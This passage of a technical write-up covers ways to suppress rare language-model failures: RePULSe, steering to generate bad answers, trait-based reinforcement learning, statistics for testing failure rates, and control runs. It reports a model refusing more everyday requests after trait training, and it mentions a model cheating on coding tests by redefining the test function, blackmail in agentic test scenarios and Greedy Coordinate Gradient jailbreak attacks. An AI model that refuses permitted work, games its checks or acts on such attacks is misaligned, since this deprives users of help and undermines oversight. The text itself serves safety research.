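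RePULSe also does not use unlikelihood training, which multiplies each token's penalty by the token's probability divided by one minus that probability. This would shrink the penalty on a token with a probability of 0.1% to about a thousandth of its size, which would bring back the weakness that RePULSe is designed to avoid.

### How well RePULSe worked

The toy experiment used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with one prompt, "This man is a", and answers of at most two tokens. An answer counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, mostly swear words. With so few possible answers, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad one instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average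 reward.

The larger experiments trained two models on 20,000 prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful answers.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Reward below which an answer counts as bad | −5 | −7 |
| Test answers per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Number of runs per method | 10 | 5 |
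| Training compute per run | About 2 GPU-hours | About 16 GPU-hours |

The baselines were PPO, a simpler policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, and REINFORCE with a penalty on low rewards. A fourth baseline used RePULSe's loss but drew its bad answers from the policy itself. RePULSe samples from two models, so each step takes about twice as much computation. To make the comparison fair, every method generated the same number of answers, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates.

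The measure of performance was average return, the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the larger setting, RePULSe improved the best available trade-off between average return and the rate of bad answers. In the smaller setting, the improvement appeared where bad answers were rarest. The advantage was greater in both settings when all methods made the same number of policy updates.

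Zhao and colleagues plot the rates of bad answers without listing the numbers, but another of their measurements suggests how low the rates were. They calculated the average return of the worst 0.01% of answers in the smaller setting and the worst 0.3% in the larger, choosing these shares so that the rewards would be similar to those of the bad answers. At such rates, a single run would have about five bad answers out of 50,000 in the smaller setting, or 30 out of 10,000 in the larger, so the comparison depends heavily on averaging over several runs.

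Once training has converged, making bad answers rarer must lower the average return. This is because the penalty for moving away from the starting model causes even the policy with the highest return to give a bad answer occasionally.

A more serious weakness is that the experiment used the same reward model for training and for identifying bad test answers. If the reward model missed some kind of harmful answer, training would not penalise it and the test would not count it. An independent judge, or people reading a sample of high-reward answers, could find such cases.

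RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated attack that adds a short string of text to a prompt and adjusts it to draw out a harmful answer. They attacked ten prompts and sampled 1,000 answers to each altered prompt. An attack succeeded if even one answer fell below the reward threshold, and fewer attacks succeeded against RePULSe than against the baselines. This is a strict test, since a model that gives bad answers 0.1% of the time would fail it 63% of the time. But ten prompts are too few to show how well the protection extends to other requests.

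### Where RePULSe might stop working

The experiments used models of up to about a billion parameters and answers of up to 100 tokens. The policies had little left to gain from training, so RePULSe lost little by making half as many updates as the baselines. When Zhao and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did much worse than baselines with twice as many updates. A developer would therefore do better to add RePULSe late in training.

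The proposal also has to sample bad answers before it can learn to produce them. If it starts as a copy of a policy that gives bad answers 0.01% of the time, one pass over 20,000 prompts with five answers each will produce about ten bad answers. The gradual pull of the exponential target may help, but Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for models that are already well trained. One untested remedy is to start the proposal from a version of the model steered or fine-tuned towards the failure.

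A capable proposal model would itself be dangerous because it is trained to produce harmful answers. A developer would need to protect it from theft or accidental release and might delete it after training.

### Producing harmful answers by steering

Researchers have also used steering to produce harmful answers, though for training classifiers that detect such answers. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tried this for four faults:

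- unfaithfulness, where an answer contradicts or goes beyond a supplied document
- toxicity
- hallucination, where the model makes things up
- sycophancy, where it tells users what they want to hear.

They estimated a steering direction for each fault from 128 pairs of bad and good answers and used it to generate new bad answers of up to 256 tokens. They replaced the bad answers in a classifier's training data with these generated answers and tested the classifier on real ones. For comparison, they trained classifiers on bad answers that the model wrote when prompted to misbehave.

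Classifiers trained on the best steered data beat those trained on prompted data for three of the four faults, but most steering settings did not beat prompting. Steering every layer of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 beat prompting in 19 of 28 runs for unfaithfulness, eight for sycophancy, two for hallucination and none for toxicity. Steering a single layer, which Deshpande and colleagues tried only for unfaithfulness, beat prompting in 12 of 24 runs. Comparing the best of 28 steered runs with a single prompted run also favours steering, since some of the 28 would do well by chance.

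Stronger steering made the fault more obvious but the text less coherent. It also made the answers more alike in seven of eight combinations of model and fault. Making the fault more obvious did not always improve the classifiers. A score that combined obviousness, coherence and variety predicted more consistently which data would work.

No one has shown that these steered answers would work as negatives in reinforcement learning. A trainer would need to generate them from the current policy on the training prompts and add them to the normal rollouts. The trainer would also need a judge to confirm that each steered answer was harmful. The answers would have to be varied, because if they all expressed the same kind of dishonesty, the policy could learn to avoid only that kind.

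The length of steered answers also needs checking. If they were always shorter than normal answers, the policy could learn to write longer answers instead of more honest ones. Stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller OLMo model's answers and lengthened those of the 32-billion-parameter version.

The classifier experiment suggests a preliminary test that takes little compute. A developer could train a small classifier on steered failures and see whether it recognises natural ones. If it does not, the two probably have little in common, and penalising the steered answers is unlikely to help. If it does, a reinforcement learning run would still be needed to check that the benefit carries over. The classifier could also serve as part of the reward, which would improve detection but would not make the failure more frequent in training.

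*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software for applying written rules to language models, warns that asking a model for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects that model's safety training instead of the rules. A cautious model may return mostly harmless text, and training another model to reject that text makes it refuse too much.

### Training on good behaviour instead

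OpenAI researchers took the opposite approach in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), rewarding good behaviour in difficult situations. They published the work in June 2026 as a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, with a longer paper. They used a language model to write conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

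These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The resulting model beat a baseline with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 evaluations showed a significant improvement and three showed a significant decline.

The gains came from the rewards, since training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness produced no significant improvement on ten representative tests. Even when the extra conversations covered only health, the model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. This breadth is useful for faults with no single source. Across OpenAI's models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between scores on different alignment tests.

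The model also refused more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only prompts that both models answered.

These results are average scores, which don't show how often rare failures occur. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, for example, health-only training raised the score from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best, so cheating was common both before and after. The trait-trained model scored a perfect 1.000 on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, but if that test had 100 independent prompts, a true failure rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible. RePULSe has only been tested on small models, but its experiments did measure the rate of rare bad answers directly.

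Trait training has the separate benefit of making the model more resistant to pressure. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trait-trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, and the trait-trained model deteriorated less than one that had no reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might therefore account for the difference in that test.

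Anthropic reports a similar success from training Claude on good examples, a small set of conversations in which the model advises users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced the measured rate of agentic misalignment to zero. Agentic misalignment means harmful actions, such as blackmail, by a model working as an agent in test scenarios.

Jagadeesh and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers induced misbehaviour during training without penalising it. Wichers and colleagues (2025) studied inoculation prompting, in which the trainer instructs a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave when the instruction is absent. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used a similar intervention to reduce the broader misalignment that can develop when a model learns to cheat for reward. Unlike when a trainer penalises instructed failures, these methods require the instruction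 to stay in the prompt during the update, so that the model associates the misbehaviour with being told to misbehave.

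## Testing whether the failure is gone and what else changed

A falling failure rate during training does not show that the finished model has stopped failing. The developer needs to know how often the model fails on new prompts when nobody is provoking it, and whether training damaged anything else. A full test has six steps:

1. Before training, write down what counts as a failure, the target rate and the sampling settings, and set aside prompts that training will never use.
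2. Count failures on those prompts before and after training, without steering, special instructions or supplied openings.
3. Do the same on prompts that are known to trigger the failure.
4. Read a sample of the answers that the detector passed, to see what it misses.
5. Test useful behaviour that resembles the failure, then general abilities.
6. Train control models to find out why the rate fell.

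### How many answers to sample

If the true failure rate is p, then n independent answers contain no failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 10,000 answers fails, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 0.03%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit, $1-0.025^{1/n}$, or 0.037% here. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns against the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed answers. If none of them failed, no resample contains a failure, and the interval shrinks to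 zero.

Showing that training lowered the rate takes a comparison of two models. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each model must give about

$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers. The 1.960 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 0.5% to 0.25%,

$$n = \frac{7.85\times(0.004975+0.002494)}{0.0025^2} \approx 9{,}400.$$

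Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.05% takes about 2,100 answers per model, but detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000. With 47,000 answers per model, the developer would expect about 47 failures before training and 23 after.

These calculations assume one planned test. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.05% and the developer samples 2,000 answers at each of five checkpoints, intending to stop at the first clean result. Each check has a 37% chance of being clean, so there is a 90% chance that at least one will be. A better approach is to monitor training on one set of prompts and keep another for a single final test.

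### When a few prompts cause most of the failures

Ten answers to one prompt tell the developer less than single answers to ten prompts, because a prompt that causes one failure will often cause more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty. If each of m prompts gets K answers, and x is a prompt's own failure rate, the variance of the measured average is

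$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average failure rate is 0.5% because 1% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. With one answer to each of 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.07 percentage points. With ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, it is 0.17 points, the same as with about 1,800 independent answers. Software that treats all 10,000 answers as independent would report 0.07 points in both cases.

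Taking several answers per prompt weakens clean results more. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is prone to the failure and fails half the time, for an average rate of 0.05%. A test of 10,000 different prompts with one answer each would miss the failure less than 1% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with ten answers each would miss it 37% of the time, because it would often include no prone prompt. In the worst case, where a prompt either always fails or never does, the n in 3/n is the number of prompts, so the bound after this second test is 0.3% instead of 0.03%.

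Benchmarks can have the same problem. MGSM, on which the Qwen team's steered runs gained most, contains 250 math questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that accounting for the relatedness of each question's ten versions raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's MGSM score from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

A comparison should give both models the same prompts and analyse the difference on each prompt. Suppose training halves the failure rate on every prone prompt in the example above, from 50% to 25%. By Miller's formula, detecting this takes about 6,300 prompts with one answer each, fewer than the 9,400 for unpaired samples. With ten answers per prompt, it takes about 1,300 prompts but 13,000 answers. The ten-answer estimate is rough because only about 13 of those prompts would be prone.

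Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, show how concentrated failures can be. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. In one juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. They counted a failure only when a majority vote over many answers was wrong, which filters out random errors and makes failures look more concentrated than they would for single answers.

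They used the pattern to save computation by sampling failure-prone versions more often and correcting for this with importance weights. In the best case, this needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling to reach the same precision. A developer could similarly sample prompts that tend to cause loops more often, as long as the test keeps some ordinary prompts in case new kinds of failure appear there.

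### Estimating rates that are too low to count

Measuring very rare failures by ordinary sampling may be impractical. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from a model steered to produce harmful answers more often, then use importance weights to estimate the unsteered model's rate.

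Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get the direction from fine-tuning itself. Let M be the model before fine-tuning and N the model after it. For a possible next token u after text h, they define a family of models by

$$\log p_\alpha(u\mid h) = \log p_M(u\mid h)+\alpha\big[\log p_M(u\mid h)-\log p_N(u\mid h)\big]-\log Z_\alpha(h),$$

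where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the original. Positive values reverse the fine-tuning and go further, which should make a suppressed failure common enough to count.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 answers from each model usually contained no failures, so it could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The researchers used the token probabilities of those failures to work out how quickly failures become less common as α falls, then extended that trend down to the two real models.

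In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. The tests covered one model and short pieces of code, so nobody knows how well the method would work on loops of thousands of tokens.

Importance weighting can only count failures that the amplified model produces. In one test, none of the natural failures matched any of the amplified ones, and the weighted estimate was about one-eightieth of the true count. Extending the trend gave an estimate within about 30% of the true count on that test, but only an eighth of the true count on another. Natural and amplified failures overlapped almost completely in most of the 12 tests on longer code, but hardly at all in three. Injected negatives may have the same gap, so a developer who penalises induced loops should sort natural loops into kinds and check which kinds the injection method never produces.

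### Finding the failures that users would see

The final test should use the settings that users will have. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise in the scores, since this changes the behaviour under test. A developer checking for loops should also test at temperature zero if anyone will run the model that way. The length limit should match real use, because a test that stops at 4,000 tokens can't detect a loop that starts at 10,000.

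Prompts known to trigger the failure need fresh answers from both the old and new models, because the old model may have failed on some of them only by chance. If the trigger set consists of 50 prompts on which the old model failed once, comparing the new model's failure count with the original 50 out of 50 could show a large improvement even if training had no effect.

The developer should report results on this set separately from those on ordinary prompts, and sample many answers to each prompt in it. Angell and colleagues found that sampling repeatedly produced a harmful answer to many more prompts than sampling once.

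The detector's errors also affect the result. If it catches 60% of failures, zero detections in 10,000 answers put an upper bound of about 0.05% on the true rate, rather than the 0.03% for a detector that catches every failure. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers, the measured rate will stay near 0.1% even if no real failures remain. Missed loops are fairly easy to find, since the developer can read every unflagged answer that reached the length limit. Missed code-switching and dishonesty have no such marker, so the developer has to read a random sample of unflagged answers to find them.

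### When injected text is recognisable

Injected failures can differ from ordinary answers in ways unrelated to the failure. An independent researcher ran into this problem in an experiment posted online in 2026, while trying to stop Qwen3-4B from cheating on programming problems. The experiment used the setup from *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark for cheating that a model learns during training and almost never shows beforehand. The model could pass by redefining the function that ran the tests.

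The researcher tried to confine the cheating to a removable part of the model. They calculated a steering direction from pairs of cheating and honest solutions, then used it to sort the training solutions. Updates from solutions that looked like cheating went to the removable part, which the researcher switched off for testing. To save time, the researcher also added about four ready-made cheating solutions to each batch for the first 30 steps, alongside about 28 solutions the model wrote itself.

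| Direction used for sorting | Cheating rate in testing |
|---|---|
| No sorting | 32.3% |
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0% |
| Random numbers | 9.4% |

A direction about vampires and werewolves, which is unrelated to cheating, worked as well as the real one. All the injected solutions were cheats, so anything that separated injected text from the model's own text also separated much of the cheating from the honest solutions. Each measurement used only 32 prompts, so the gap between 0% and 9.4% may be due to chance, but the drop from 32.3% is large.

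The researcher then tested the directions on solutions from a run without injection, scoring them from 0 to 1 on a measure that mainly penalises false alarms. No direction made without labels from that run scored above 0.5, while one fitted to the true labels scored 0.69.

Rare-negative augmentation has the same imbalance, because the trainer steers only the rollouts that are supposed to fail. Some of the Qwen team's training carried over to unsteered answers, but part of it may only have taught the model to recognise steered text.

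As a control, the researcher proposes injecting an equal number of honest solutions from the same source. When the failure is looping, the trainer could steer one more rollout in an unrelated direction and score it on its merits. Signs of steering would then no longer predict a low reward. However, the model would also learn to imitate the wording of good steered answers. A trainer could limit this effect by giving these answers a small weight.

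### Useful behaviour that resembles the failure

A model can stop looping by becoming reluctant to repeat anything. Because the features that drive loops are also active in useful repetition, the developer should test tasks such as these:

- quoting a passage word for word
- repeating the user's request before answering it
- copying a long table or a block of code
- writing a list whose items all begin the same way
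- writing a song with a refrain.

The answers need separate checks for missing repetition and repetition that doesn't stop. Copies of different lengths are useful because a model may copy three lines correctly but break off after thirty. These tests can be much smaller than the test for the failure itself, since detecting a drop from 95% to 90% requires about 430 independent answers per model.

For code-switching, the corresponding tests are translation into the suppressed language, ordinary conversation in it, and English answers that need a foreign name or quotation. In the Qwen team's code-switching experiments, none of the methods changed the Flores translation score by more than 0.25 points. But the team published only one score for the whole test, so translation into Chinese alone could have declined without the score showing it.

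Damage can also appear in unrelated abilities. *Qwen-Scope* reports that Qwen3-8B's HellaSwag score fell from 42.5 to 34.5 with the simple penalty on tokens of the unwanted language. Its translation score was stable, so a developer who had tested only translation would have missed the drop.

Testing many abilities makes false alarms likely. Even if nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all the comparisons, including any the developer might prefer to leave out.

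### Four control runs

If the failure rate falls, the injected failures may not be the reason. Each of the following runs rules out one other explanation. All of them should start from the same model and use the same prompts.

Ordinary training with equal compute shows what more training alone would do. The ordinary run may need more groups or steps to match the compute of the run with injection, because a long injected loop can more than triple the number of tokens in a group. If the ordinary run reduces the failure just as much, injection has no advantage.

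Adding a low reward to the group without training on its text tests whether the benefit comes from the changed advantages. The cleanest version generates the loop and includes its reward when computing the group's advantages, but leaves its text out of the update, so the normal rollouts get exactly the same advantages as in the main run. If mathematics scores improve in this run too, the cause is the extra signal from saturated groups, though similar extra rewards often lowered scores in earlier mathematics experiments. If looping also falls as much as in the main run, the model didn't need to train on the loop.

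Steering along a random direction, with the same low reward, tests whether any damaged text would work as well as loops. The same α can change the model by very different amounts in different directions. Reichherzer and colleagues had a similar problem with six fine-tuned versions of one model, whose failure rates lined up only when plotted against the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. A developer could therefore choose α so that the divergence matches that of the loop steering. Since the vampire direction did better than random numbers, it makes sense to try both a random direction and a meaningful but unrelated one. The trainer should discard any of these rollouts that loop. If this control works as well as the main run, the repetition features are unnecessary.

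The last run injects nothing and penalizes natural failures more heavily. If that removes the failure, the problem was the reward, not the rarity of the failure. If it doesn't but injection does, that is good evidence that the model needed more examples.

Suppose that a model loops in 0.50% of answers before training and that the runs end at the following rates.

| Run | Final rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.44% |
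| Extra low reward without text | 0.43% |
| Larger penalty on natural loops | 0.38% |
| Steering along a random direction | 0.30% |
| Steered loops | 0.06% |

With 10,000 independent answers per run, the first three results are too close to tell apart. Ordinary training accounts for 0.06 percentage points of the fall, the random direction for another 0.14, and steering towards loops for another 0.24. The developer could conclude that the repetition in the injected text matters. Penalising damaged text may also have an effect, but the difference between 44 loops with ordinary training and 30 with the random direction could be due to chance.

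Repeating the training would show how much the result varies between runs, which a larger test of one model can't. If two runs of the same method end at 0.30% and 0.10%, the 0.24-point difference could be partly luck. Three runs each of the main method and the strongest control would be more useful than a very precise measurement of one model.

### Symptoms, causes and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
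|---|---|---|
| Injected failures become less probable, but natural ones don't | The model has learned to avoid signs of the injection | Add comparable good examples, or induce the failure in another way |
| Steered rollouts stop looping, but the model still loops without steering | The model has learned to counteract the steering, or the direction no longer fits it | Switch steering off when computing the update, and find the direction again |
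| The rate falls on ordinary prompts but not on trigger prompts | Training contained too few prompts of that kind | Add similar prompts, and keep the test prompts out of training |
| The rate falls at the training temperature but not at zero | The failure depends on the sampling settings | Sample some training rollouts at a low temperature |
| The detector finds few loops, but many answers reach the length limit | The loops have taken a form that the detector misses | Read those answers and widen the definition |
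| The test finds no failures but covers few prompts | The test may have missed the prone prompts | Test more prompts with fewer answers each |
| Copying or translation gets worse | The penalty also affects useful behaviour | Reward correct copying or translation in training, and penalise fewer tokens |
| Wrong answers become more common on hard prompts | The injected failure makes ordinary errors look good by comparison | Calculate the baseline from normal rollouts only |
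| Answers become less varied, or general scores fall | The negative updates are too strong | Inject into fewer groups, or fade the penalty on very unlikely text |
| A random direction works as well as the chosen one | The content of the injected failure doesn't matter | Use the simpler method, and check the result with another training run |
| The failure returns after injection stops | Later training is undoing the correction | Resume injection at a lower frequency |
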